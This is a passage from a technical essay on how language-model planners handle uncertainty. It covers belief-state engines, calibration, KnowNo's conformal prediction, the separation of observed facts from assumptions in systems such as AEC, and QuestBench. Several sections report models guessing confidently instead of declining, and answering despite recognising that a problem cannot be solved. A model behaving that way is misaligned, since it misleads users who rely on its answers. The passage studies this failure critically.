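A language model that plans in text has no comparable record of its belief, only the conversation so far. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine adds a separate program that stores the probabilities and updates them by the formula above. At each step, the language model receives only the current probabilities and a fixed description of the task. It doesn't receive its earlier replies, so it can't treat a guess in one of them as evidence.

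The main test was a version of the tiger puzzle in which a sound indicates the right door 85% of the time. Listening again costs 1 point, opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Each game starts with one sound, and opening a door on that evidence alone has an expected score of

$$0.85\cdot10-0.15\cdot100=-6.5.$$

If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability rises to about 97% and the expected score to 6.7, before subtracting the point for listening.

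GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played 40 games in each of three set-ups. When it was given only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately every time and chose correctly in 32 games. It did the same when it kept a written summary of its belief. When it was given the engine's probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38 games.

With the updating switched off, both doors stayed at 50% and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, so it was evidently using the probabilities.

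The evidence for a better score is weaker. In a separate run of the complete system, the model was right in 21 of 25 games (84%), not much better than the 80% without the engine. The average score in the main test was 3.06, compared with −12 for the other set-ups. The paper says the confidence interval around 3.06 excludes zero, but the interval it reports, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero. On a larger task, attacking a simulated network with 64 possible states, the scores of the three set-ups did not differ significantly, and the written summary had the highest average.

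The paper's abstract mentions six baselines, ten tests with parts of the system changed and a replication on an open model. Only two of the baselines and three of the tests were run, and the replication was not. The missing baselines include QMDP and another conventional planner, which could have used the same probabilities without a language model, so it is unclear what the language model contributes once the engine has updated them.

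Giving a model an explicit belief also doesn't make it search over later steps. The paper describes a prompt that tells the model to choose the action with the best expected immediate reward. In the tiger puzzle, this is enough to make it listen again after one sound, because losing 1 point is better than the expected loss of 6.5 from opening a door. On the building plot, a model following the same rule would order surveys forever, because another survey, at 1, always costs less than a foundation.

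The puzzle's rules specify how often the sound is right, so the engine can start with correct numbers. For the plot, somebody would have to supply the 0.3 probability that the ground is soft and the accuracy of the drill. If a language model guessed those numbers, the engine would use them just as it would use measured ones.

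## Calibrated confidence and the decision to ask

So far, we have assumed that the builder's 0.3 probability of soft ground is correct. A planner that produces its own probabilities may get them wrong, and we can't tell from a single plot of land, because a 30% forecast is consistent with both soft and firm ground. Checking the planner's probabilities requires many forecasts and a record of what the ground turned out to be in each case.

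A planner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version of this definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote about weather forecasters. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses.

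Suppose a planner makes forecasts for 1,000 plots, and surveyors later examine all of them:

| Stated probability of soft ground | Plots | Soft plots | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 80% | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The planner is calibrated in the middle row and overconfident in the other two. The Brier score condenses such a record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for soft ground and 0 for firm:

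$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2.$$

This planner scores 0.190, where lower is better. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.014 of that. The other 0.176 would remain even if the planner had stated 16%, 30% and 65%, because those estimates still wouldn't distinguish the soft plots from the others in each row.

A planner that assigns every plot a 30% chance of being soft is perfectly calibrated, since 300 of the 1,000 plots are soft, but its estimates don't distinguish soft plots from firm ones. Its Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than that of the miscalibrated planner in the table. If both had to classify each plot as firm or soft, it would be right 70% of the time and the planner in the table 76%.

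The planner in the table still costs the builder more than the one that always gives 30%. At a price of 1, a survey is worth buying if the chance of soft ground is between about 3% and 87.5%, so the planner that always gives 30% surveys every plot and spends 13.4 on average. The planner in the table skips the survey on the 500 plots in the top row and pours footings, which costs an average of 16.4 on those plots instead of 12.28. Its average over all 1,000 plots is 15.46. Its error in the bottom row adds no cost, because a survey is worth buying at both 65% and 80%.

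There may also be a worse problem in the top row. Suppose half of its plots are on a hill, where 2% are soft, and half are in a valley, where 30% are. The planner calculates correctly but uses 2% for the valley plots too, so it expects footings there to cost 10.8 and values the survey at 0.64. Since the survey costs 1, the planner skips it and pours footings, which have a true expected cost of 22.

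One fix is to replace each stated probability with its observed frequency, which turns 2% into 16%. The planner would then survey all 500 plots, which removes the loss in the valley but wastes 0.36 per plot on the hill, and 16% is still wrong for both places. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by calibrating within groups. It predicts whether answers from the model Qwen3-8B are correct, groups them by topic and by features of the written reasoning, and checks the error on the worst topic as well as the average error.

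A planner can be calibrated on every question it considers and still overlook the one that matters. If it never assigns a probability to ground conditions, the calibration table will omit them. The table also weights all questions equally, so a thousand good forecasts about door widths would outweigh a few bad ones about foundations.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

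Their explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. This stage favors calibration because training pushes the model to scale some probabilities up or down whenever that alone would improve its predictions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

This kind of calibration doesn't prevent guessing, though. If 70% of plots are firm and a model writes "the ground is firm" for 70% of plots, it matches the frequencies, but each of those sentences is still a sampled assumption. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

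Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores below "I don't know" and on average scores above it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Under 1-or-0 scoring, a request for clarification also earns nothing, which discourages a planner from asking when it should.

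The paper proposes deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and telling the model so. A model that is right with probability $c$ then gains from answering if

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which is the same as $c>t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) With a confidence of 0.7, answering scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should say "I don't know". With 0.8, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer.

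The building plot involves the same kind of decision. Footings beat piles only if the ground is more than 80% likely to be firm, the threshold a penalty of 4 would set on the exam. But the exam has no equivalent of the survey, which gives the answer for a small fee.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects an attempt to reduce guessing. They used a consistency check in which a model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the check improved the scores of all four models tested, at every penalty.

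That supports the claim about incentives, but the experiment didn't involve training a model under the new marking, so it doesn't show how much guessing would disappear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source of pressure to guess. People who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and the reward models trained on their ratings reproduce that preference. Changing how benchmarks count errors would not remove it.

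*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the incentive account as one of three explanations, alongside raters' preferences and a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. The 2025 preprint reasonably counters the proof with the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know", which would make no such errors. Such a program would be of little use for writing plans.

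Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes a critic, Xing, who argues that consumers want confident answers to any question, so business incentives work against the remedy. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that behaves well when given a 75% threshold might not infer that footings on this plot require 80%.

### KnowNo: ask if more than one option survives

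A robot in a kitchen is told to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask about such things, and it became the starting point for a line of later planners. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four candidates for the next step. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
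2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which candidate is right. The probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E serve as its confidence in the options.
3. The software removes every option whose confidence is too low.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The letters are there because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so comparing the candidates' own probabilities would penalize longer ones.

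The method for setting the cut-off is called conformal prediction. The researchers collect $N$ scenarios like those the robot will face and label the right option in each. For every scenario they record a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. If they accept an error rate of $\epsilon$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position

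$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.

Take 19 scenarios and an accepted error rate of 10%. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. Options with a confidence of at least 0.3 stay:

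| Option | Confidence | 1 − confidence | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | 0.62 | Yes |
| The other three options together | 0.07 | At least 0.93 each | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl. If the confidences had been 0.75 and 0.2, it would have gone ahead with the plastic one.

The 90% comes from a short counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, and in those cases the right option is kept.

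This argument does not require the model's confidences to be calibrated. A model that often gives the right option a low confidence will produce high scores, which raise the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

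With only 19 scenarios, an unlucky selection could produce a poor cut-off. The researchers used 400 and made the setting slightly stricter, so that the selection they drew would meet the target with 99% probability. Labeling the scenarios took one and a half to four hours.

If each step of a plan had a separate 90% guarantee, errors would accumulate over the steps, as they do with assumptions. Ren and colleagues instead score each calibration sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step. A cut-off calculated from those scores keeps the right option at every step in 90% of sequences.

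### What the robots did

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table in response to vague instructions, such as moving "a few blocks" or putting one object next to another with no side specified. KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success across three kinds of vagueness, with 200 trials of each method per kind.

The main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence exceeds the target. That would work if the confidences were calibrated. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Asking the model whether it was certain also did well at some levels, but gave the user no way to choose the success rate. Running the model with 20 different prompts and counting its answers was also competitive, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 runs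 produced the right option.

The researchers then ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
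| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking roughly doubled the success rate in food sorting, and the amount of asking depended on whether the robot used KnowNo or Simple Set. The arm needed help at least once in 92% of its sorting trials, so a person had to be at hand nearly all the time. The kitchen results also show a gap between choosing the right step and carrying it out. The guarantee covers only the choice, so a robot can still pick the right bowl and then drop it.

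### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average over tasks. If 80% of the instructions are clear and the robot always gets those right, it can fail half of the ambiguous ones and still meet the target. Someone who gives mostly ambiguous instructions would then see a success rate well below 90%.

The counting argument also fails if the new task comes from a different source from the earlier scenarios. Scenarios from an office kitchen, for example, provide no guarantee on a building site.

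The right step has to be on the list as well. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", helps because it counts as the right answer when all four candidates are wrong. If it passes the confidence cutoff, the person can supply the missing step. But the model still has to give it enough confidence, and the robot can't name what is missing. Ren and colleagues add that the text must describe the relevant objects correctly and that the person must answer faithfully. The last condition is hard to meet for the plot, because if "pour footings" and "drive piles" both pass the cutoff, the planner will ask the builder, who doesn't know what the ground is like either.

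The rule doesn't take prices into account. Suppose the model gives footings a confidence of 0.75 and piles 0.22, with the cut-off still at 0.7. Only footings pass, so the planner pours them without asking. If 0.22 is the true chance of soft ground, a survey would be worth 6.24, more than six times its price. A lower accepted error rate might make the planner ask here, but the planner would also ask more often about choices where a mistake costs almost nothing.

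### Later systems

KnowNo uses the model's confidences as they are. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model for the later conformal step, so that fewer wrong options remain in the prediction set. It reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, so the number of questions seems the natural thing to reduce with a better one.

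Other work applies conformal prediction to different outputs. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses it when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit the store before the workshop". *ENCP* (2026) uses it for robots that navigate by combining written directions with visual input.

A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), mentions two further changes relevant to the plot. Liang and colleagues (2024) separate ambiguity from difficulty as causes of a planner's uncertainty. A person can clear up an ambiguous instruction by answering a question, but may be no better than the model at a hard problem. Seo and colleagues (2026) revise plans against explicit assumptions, so the plan records an unsupported fact explicitly rather than only as low confidence in a step.

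### How current models do

The 2026 experiment with stated penalties also tests calibration. Kalai and colleagues ran it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than today's leading models. At a penalty of 1, all four scored above zero. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were correct, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough.

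These were hard factual questions, and a model may be better calibrated elsewhere. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. KnowNo also asks the model a multiple-choice question, but a planner that writes "the ground is firm (90%)" in the middle of a paragraph is doing something less like those tests.

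Being calibrated on answerable questions is also different from noticing that a question has no answer yet. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some questions had unknown answers or false premises, and others left out necessary information, as the builder's brief does. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones.

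Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. It reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. One possible reason is that the training often uses right-or-wrong marking, which rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining. That would fit Kalai and colleagues' account, though the result alone doesn't establish it.

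Reasoning does help when the question contains everything needed for the answer, as it did with the running totals. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

Models may fail to decline even when they can recognize that they should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, yet often don't abstain when it can't, and it proposes a method to make them abstain more often. There is also evidence that developers can change how often models decline. On the factual questions used in the 2026 experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while the later GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.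 o4-mini still scored slightly higher on plain accuracy.

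## Keeping observed facts apart from assumptions

Developers can train a model to decline more often. They can also leave the model as it is and put the safeguard in the software around it. The software then records, for every fact a plan uses, whether somebody observed it or the planner assumed it. It lets the planner commit to a step, meaning start it for real, only when observed facts support the step's preconditions. For the plot, the record might look like this:

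| Fact | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the plot | 20 by 30 meters | Observed | The owner's brief |
| Cellar | None | Observed | The owner's answer to a question |
| Ground | Firm | Assumed | The model's prediction, probability 0.7 |

The planner may use the last row to sketch and price a design with footings, but it may not order the concrete until a survey has changed "assumed" to "observed". Even a predicted probability of 0.99 would not be enough, because the rule depends on where a value came from, not how likely it is. Piles hold on any ground, so a plan with piles could go ahead without waiting for the survey.

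### Older versions of the idea

*A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing* (Petrick and Bacchus, 2002) describes a planner with separate databases for different kinds of knowledge. One holds the facts the agent knows, and a fact missing from it counts as unknown rather than false. Another holds facts that the agent will find to be true or false when it carries out a sensing action in the plan. For example, after the planner adds "survey the plot", the first database still doesn't show whether the ground is firm, but the second shows that the builder will find out. The planner can therefore branch the plan after the survey, with footings for firm ground and piles otherwise.

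In this system, an action's preconditions concern what the planner knows. Laying footings would require the planner to *know* that the ground is firm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may inspect an object only if it doesn't yet know whether the object is broken, which prevents needless repeat inspections. The system assumes that whatever the agent knows is correct. It also has no probabilities, so it can't calculate whether a survey is worth its price.

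Truth maintenance systems, which are older, keep the assumptions and track what depends on them. Such a system records the inferences that another program draws, together with the reasons for them. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labels every statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose the builder assumes firm ground (F) and a week without rain (R):

| Statement | Holds under |
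|---|---|
| The plot measures 20 by 30 meters | No assumptions |
| Footings are sufficient | F |
| The trenches stay dry | R |
| The foundation is finished by Friday | F and R together |

If the survey finds soft ground, the system withdraws the statements about footings and Friday and keeps the other two. If F and R merely contradicted each other, it would withdraw only the statement about Friday. It records a contradictory combination as a "nogood" set and never tries it again.

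Part of the idea came from a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits, which assumed that each component worked. A measurement that contradicted a prediction narrowed the fault down to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that gave the most information about the unverified assumptions. But this kind of system only records which statements depend on which assumptions, and it wouldn't stop a builder from pouring concrete based on a statement labeled F.

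*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar method for human organizations, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. In this method, an assumption is important if the plan would change significantly were it false. The assumption that the ground is firm is therefore important to a plan with footings but irrelevant to one with piles. For each important assumption that could fail, planners define warning signs to watch for (such as cracks in a neighbor's wall), actions that make the assumption more likely to hold (for example, draining the soil), and actions that prepare for its failure (such as reserving a piling rig).

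The method starts from a finished plan, because organizations rarely write their assumptions down. In Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, somebody plans a romantic dinner at a restaurant and never considers that the guest might hate seafood. One question to the guest would settle this, but only once someone notices the assumption. In the 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

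### SQ-BCP: a label for every precondition

The planner behind the toy car made from a table is called SQ-BCP (Self-Querying Bidirectional Categorical Planning). Qu, a researcher at Stanford, released it in January 2026. It has a fixed routine for the preconditions it labels unknown:

1. Try to add a step that establishes the missing fact, for example by measuring something or preparing a material. The number of attempts is limited.
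2. If that fails, ask one question.
3. If the answer doesn't help, drop the candidate step that needed the fact.

A step can enter the plan only once all its preconditions are known. The finished plan must also pass exact checks on resources, time and goals, plus a compatibility check borrowed from category theory, the mathematics of how things compose.

On the plot, the added step might well be the survey. The routine ignores prices, though, so it could commission a survey for 1 before asking the owner, who may have an old ground report. The toy-car example doesn't follow the stated order anyway, since the question about the shape of the table legs comes before the search for a way to reshape them.

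Qu tested the method on how-to instructions from WikiHow and on recipes, after removing some of the facts a plan would need. Every method could question a simulated user, who always answered truthfully. The table shows the share of plans that used missing or wrong resources when each method ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | WikiHow | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 83.2% | 64.1% |
| Self-Ask, which has the model pose questions as it reasons | 26.0% | 15.7% |
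| SQ-BCP | 14.9% | 5.8% |

Self-Ask was the best of the rival methods. Moving from step-by-step reasoning to Self-Ask accounts for about five sixths of the total improvement on both sets of tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking questions. The labels and checks still removed 43% of the remaining violations on WikiHow and 63% on the recipes. The choice of model mattered about as much. With o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, SQ-BCP's violation rate on WikiHow was 28.6%, slightly worse than Self-Ask's with GPT-4o. In the hardest setting, the planner asked a simulated user around 13.5 questions per task, and a real person would be less willing to answer that many.

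Although plans have to pass exact checks on their resources, 14.9% of the accepted plans still violate resource constraints, probably because the checks work on what the language model wrote down. In the toy-car example, the inventory contains a table, a saw and a ruler. The model then proposes sanding the legs round and labels "sandpaper available" as satisfied. Nobody had mentioned sandpaper, so the label rests on an assumption sampled from the model.

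The car also has to be safe for children. The model lists "safe for children" among the effects of attaching the wheels, and the plan passes. Qu's method checks that every precondition has a label but doesn't record where the label came from.

### Active Epistemic Control: two stores

Qu's next system, Active Epistemic Control (AEC), came out in February 2026 and does record this. It keeps observed facts in one store and predictions in another. The algorithm runs as follows:

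1. A language model writes several candidate plans. Each lists its preconditions and the answer it expects for each of them. A plan with footings, for example, expects "yes" to "is the ground firm?"
2. The software lists every precondition that appears in neither store and picks one.
3. A predictor gives the probability that this precondition holds, and a separate score for its own uncertainty.
4. If the probability is too close to 0.5 or the uncertainty score is too high, the planner queries the world. The answer goes into the store of observed facts, along with anything else the query revealed.
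5. Otherwise, the planner rounds the prediction to yes or no and puts it in the store of predictions.
6. In both cases, the planner drops every candidate that expected the opposite answer. It goes back to step 2 until it runs out of open preconditions, candidates or queries.
7. It passes the best remaining candidate to a verifier that reads only the observed facts. If the plan passes, the planner commits to it. If not, the run fails.

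Predictions can therefore remove a plan from consideration, but they can't approve one.

The predictor in step 3 sees only observed facts and never earlier predictions. Suppose the planner queries whenever a probability is within 0.15 of one half, and the builder wants to know whether the trenches will stand without supports. They do so on 80% of firm plots and 10% of soft ones. With the ground unknown, the probability is

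$$0.7\cdot0.8+0.3\cdot0.1=0.59,$$

which is close enough to 0.5 to trigger a check. A planner that had already predicted "firm" and used that as an input would get 0.8 and skip the check. The rule blocks this route to self-delusion, although the predictor can still be overconfident about the ground in the first place.

### What the guarantee covers

Qu proves a lower bound on the chance that an approved plan is feasible. Let $Q$ be the set of facts observed since the start of the run, and $\varepsilon(p)$ the probability that the recorded value of fact $p$ is wrong. Then

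$$\Pr(\text{plan is feasible})\;\ge\;1-\sum_{p\in Q}\varepsilon(p).$$

The proof relies on the verifier reading only the store of observed facts, which never contains predictions. An approved plan can therefore be infeasible only if at least one recorded observation is wrong. The chance of that is at most the sum of the individual chances of error, even if the errors aren't independent. For example, if the builder's record contains a borehole result with a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer from the owner with a 2% chance and a map of the water mains with a 1% chance, the plan has at most a 13% chance of being infeasible.

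The sum includes every observation made during the run, even those the final plan doesn't use. Ten observations with an error rate of 10% each reduce the bound to zero, which makes it uninformative.

It is also easy to put the drill's error rate into the formula instead of the probability that a particular reading is wrong. Suppose 90% of plots in a district are soft and the drill is right 90% of the time. It will read "firm" on 18% of plots, and half of those will be soft. The planner therefore puts footings on soft ground on 9% of all plots, which is within the drill's 10% error rate, but half of the plots where it commits to footings are soft. To judge how far to trust a particular approved plan, one needs the probability that its reading is wrong, which depends on the district as well as the drill. AEC's store of observed facts keeps only the reading, without that probability.

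The guarantee depends on several further conditions:

- **The initial facts are correct.** Only facts observed after the start count towards the sum. If the owner's brief contains "the ground is firm" because an earlier AI system wrote it there, the sentence enters the store with an assumed error of zero.
- **The list of preconditions is complete.** The language model writes the list. If it leaves out the ground, the verifier has nothing to check and can approve footings on an unsurveyed plot.
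- **The verifier is sound.** It may derive facts from observations by fixed rules, and a rule such as "if the neighbors' plots are firm, so is this one" would let a guess through. Qu accepts that rules can turn out too permissive in practice, and suggests tightening or disabling them after failures.

The second condition seems the hardest to meet because the planner again faces the builder's original problem, a fact that nobody has represented as unknown.

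The guarantee also doesn't limit what the builder pays. If the predictor wrongly says "soft" for a firm plot, the planner drops the footings and the verifier approves piles. This plan is feasible but costs 8 more than necessary. If the builder couldn't afford piles, the planner would have discarded the only good plan. Qu describes prediction errors as affecting efficiency but not feasibility, which is true of the plans the verifier approves. A planner that makes ten independent predictions, each right 95% of the time, gets at least one wrong in about 40% of runs.

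### Where the printed algorithm fails instead of asking

On the original plot, the predictor gives firm ground a probability of 0.7, which is outside the margin of 0.15. If its uncertainty score is also low enough to avoid a query, the planner stores "firm" as a prediction and keeps the plan with footings because it matches that prediction. The planner no longer treats the ground as an open question, since it now appears in one of the stores. If the footings plan scores best, it goes to the verifier, which finds no observation of the ground and rejects it. The run fails, although a survey would have cost 1 and the planner may have had queries left.

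A more confident predictor wouldn't help, because a plan that relies on a prediction of 0.99 fails in the same way. If the design is taken literally, a plan nearly always fails if any of its preconditions is predicted. The planner drops the plan if the prediction contradicts the precondition. If the prediction matches, the verifier rejects the plan later, unless another query reveals the fact or a rule derives it.

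A simple repair is to query, before the final check, every precondition of the chosen plan that has only been predicted. Qu's prose description is closer to this, since the planner continues until all remaining candidates are verifiable or the queries run out. In the experiments, a rejection by the verifier also counts as a round of replanning, so the program that Qu tested presumably recovers somehow.

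The printed definitions seem to have a second gap. The verifier's first check tests whether a precondition has an observed value, but not whether it is the value the plan needs. Suppose the builder digs a trench to find a water pipe and sees that the ground is soft. "Firm: no" is added to the store as a side effect. The planner drops only candidates that are wrong about the pipe, because the trench was dug to find the pipe. The footings plan, which needs firm ground, then passes the first check because firmness has an observed value. The compatibility check might still catch the mistake, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

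### How well it works

The main test used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to cool an apple and put it in the microwave without knowing where the apple is. AEC averaged 98.7% success over six categories of task, and its best rival, WALL-E 2.0, averaged 98.3%. Each system fell short of 100% in two categories. On 134 tasks, a difference of 0.4 points in the overall success rate would be about half a task. AEC also uses a prediction model taken from the WALL-E line of agents, so the two systems are hardly independent.

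Part of AEC's result comes from learning between attempts. Its success rate rose from 88% to about 98% after three or four rounds of learning from failed episodes. Several older agents in the same comparison reached 91% to 95%, though some of those also learn from failure.

The ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, says more about the design:

| Version | Failure rate | Rounds of replanning |
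|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2 | 3 |
| Without the rule for choosing between querying and predicting | 4 | 5 |
| Without the verifier | 9 | 6 |

Without the verifier, the planner commits to any plan that its predictions don't rule out. If the failure rates are percentages, as the other results suggest, removing the verifier raises the number of failed tasks from about 3 to about 12. That is decent evidence against approving plans on predictions alone. However, removing the verifier removes both the check on observed facts and the compatibility check, so part of the increase may be unrelated to keeping the stores apart.

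Qu promises query efficiency in the paper's title but doesn't report the number of queries. Qu also lists a version that queries everything as a comparison, but gives no results for it. Those results would have shown how many queries the predictions save and how many plans are lost because of them.

AEC also did slightly better than its rivals on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, scoring 61.4 against 60.1 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 against 54.8 on unfamiliar ones. But the description of the experiments still lists this test as "planned" and leaves its details to a later version.

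Qu is the sole author of both papers. Huang and colleagues' coin game is independent evidence that a planner can keep to observed facts. Their restriction is stricter than AEC's. A planner relies on an unobserved fact even if it only chooses which room to explore based on a belief about where the room leads, so they would class AEC's pruning as a form of commitment.

### What other designs do with an unknown

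AEC treats an unknown precondition as a reason to refuse. *OntoAct* (2026) also separates knowledge from hypotheses, but it blocks an action only if a condition is violated or a prohibition applies, not just because a reading is missing. On the unsurveyed plot, it would let the builder pour footings unless some other rule forbade it. The better default depends on what surveys and repairs cost. Refusing is sensible when a survey costs 1 and repairs cost 40, but blocking every step whose preconditions nobody has formally confirmed would be unreasonable.

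*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a system that sits between the planner and the software that carries out actions. It identifies the remembered facts on which an action depends, then decides whether to verify them, proceed or abstain, based on the value of information and the loss if the action goes wrong. The system could therefore skip the survey for a garden shed, but it needs calibrated probabilities, which AEC's final check was designed to do without.

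*PRIME* (2026) keeps the strict rule and also addresses stopping too early. It fixes the evidence required for each conclusion before examining any data, so the model can't relax the requirements after a failed check. When evidence is missing, the software lists the open checks for the agent and can run them itself if the agent stops. For the plot, a request to approve footings would return "survey outstanding" instead of a bare refusal.

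A prediction can also enter the record once it has been tested. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), the language model's output never changes the stored state directly. The model's predictions go into a log before it acts, and ordinary software compares them with what happens. A rule counts as tested only after its predictions have matched the results. This method suits actions that the agent can easily repeat. It is less useful for a foundation, where putting up the building may be the first test of whether the ground is firm.

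Observed facts can go out of date too. Rain may soften ground that was firm when the surveyor came, and the planner then has to find everything that depended on the old result. Some 2026 systems revive truth maintenance to do this. *PACMI* (2026) applies it to an agent's memories written in ordinary language, and keeps withdrawn records because they still correctly answer questions about the past. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a language model to extract the reasons for each memory from the dialogue.

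De Kleer's system received those reasons from the program that drew the inferences, whereas a language model has to guess them from text and may miss some. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every affected statement in two of its tests when given the correct dependencies, and each search took less than a microsecond. Identifying the dependencies is harder, and if the model never recorded that the footings depend on firm ground, they will stay in the plan even after a report of soft ground.

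## Do language models ask about the facts that change a plan?

Storing facts and predictions separately helps only with gaps that the planner has listed. If someone else knows the missing fact, the planner has to work out that something is missing and ask. Researchers can test this by removing a fact from a complete problem and seeing whether a model asks for it.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose the question that would supply a missing fact in logic puzzles, planning problems and school mathematics. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to find how many are left. The right choice from its list of possible questions is to ask how many eggs she started with. Each incomplete problem can be solved with one more fact, so a program can check the model's choice.

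The planning problems involve stacking blocks. The model sees only part of the starting arrangement and must find the shortest sequence of moves to a goal. Sometimes that sequence is the same whatever the hidden part looks like. When it is, the right choice is "No questions needed". Similarly, a builder who is legally required to drive piles doesn't need to ask about the soil to decide whether to use them.

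OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of the math word problems, but on only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. Among the language models tested, an experimental Gemini 2.0 model had the best planning score, at 47%. A simple search program, limited to ten steps, scored 94%.

Difficulty with planning explains only part of the models' failure to ask the right question. When Li and colleagues counted only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, no model chose the right planning question more than 54% of the time, and scores on the logic problems hardly changed. In a separate test, the models could answer "not sure" when a problem was incomplete. "Not sure" was the correct answer for 41.8% of the planning problems, but three leading models gave it in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

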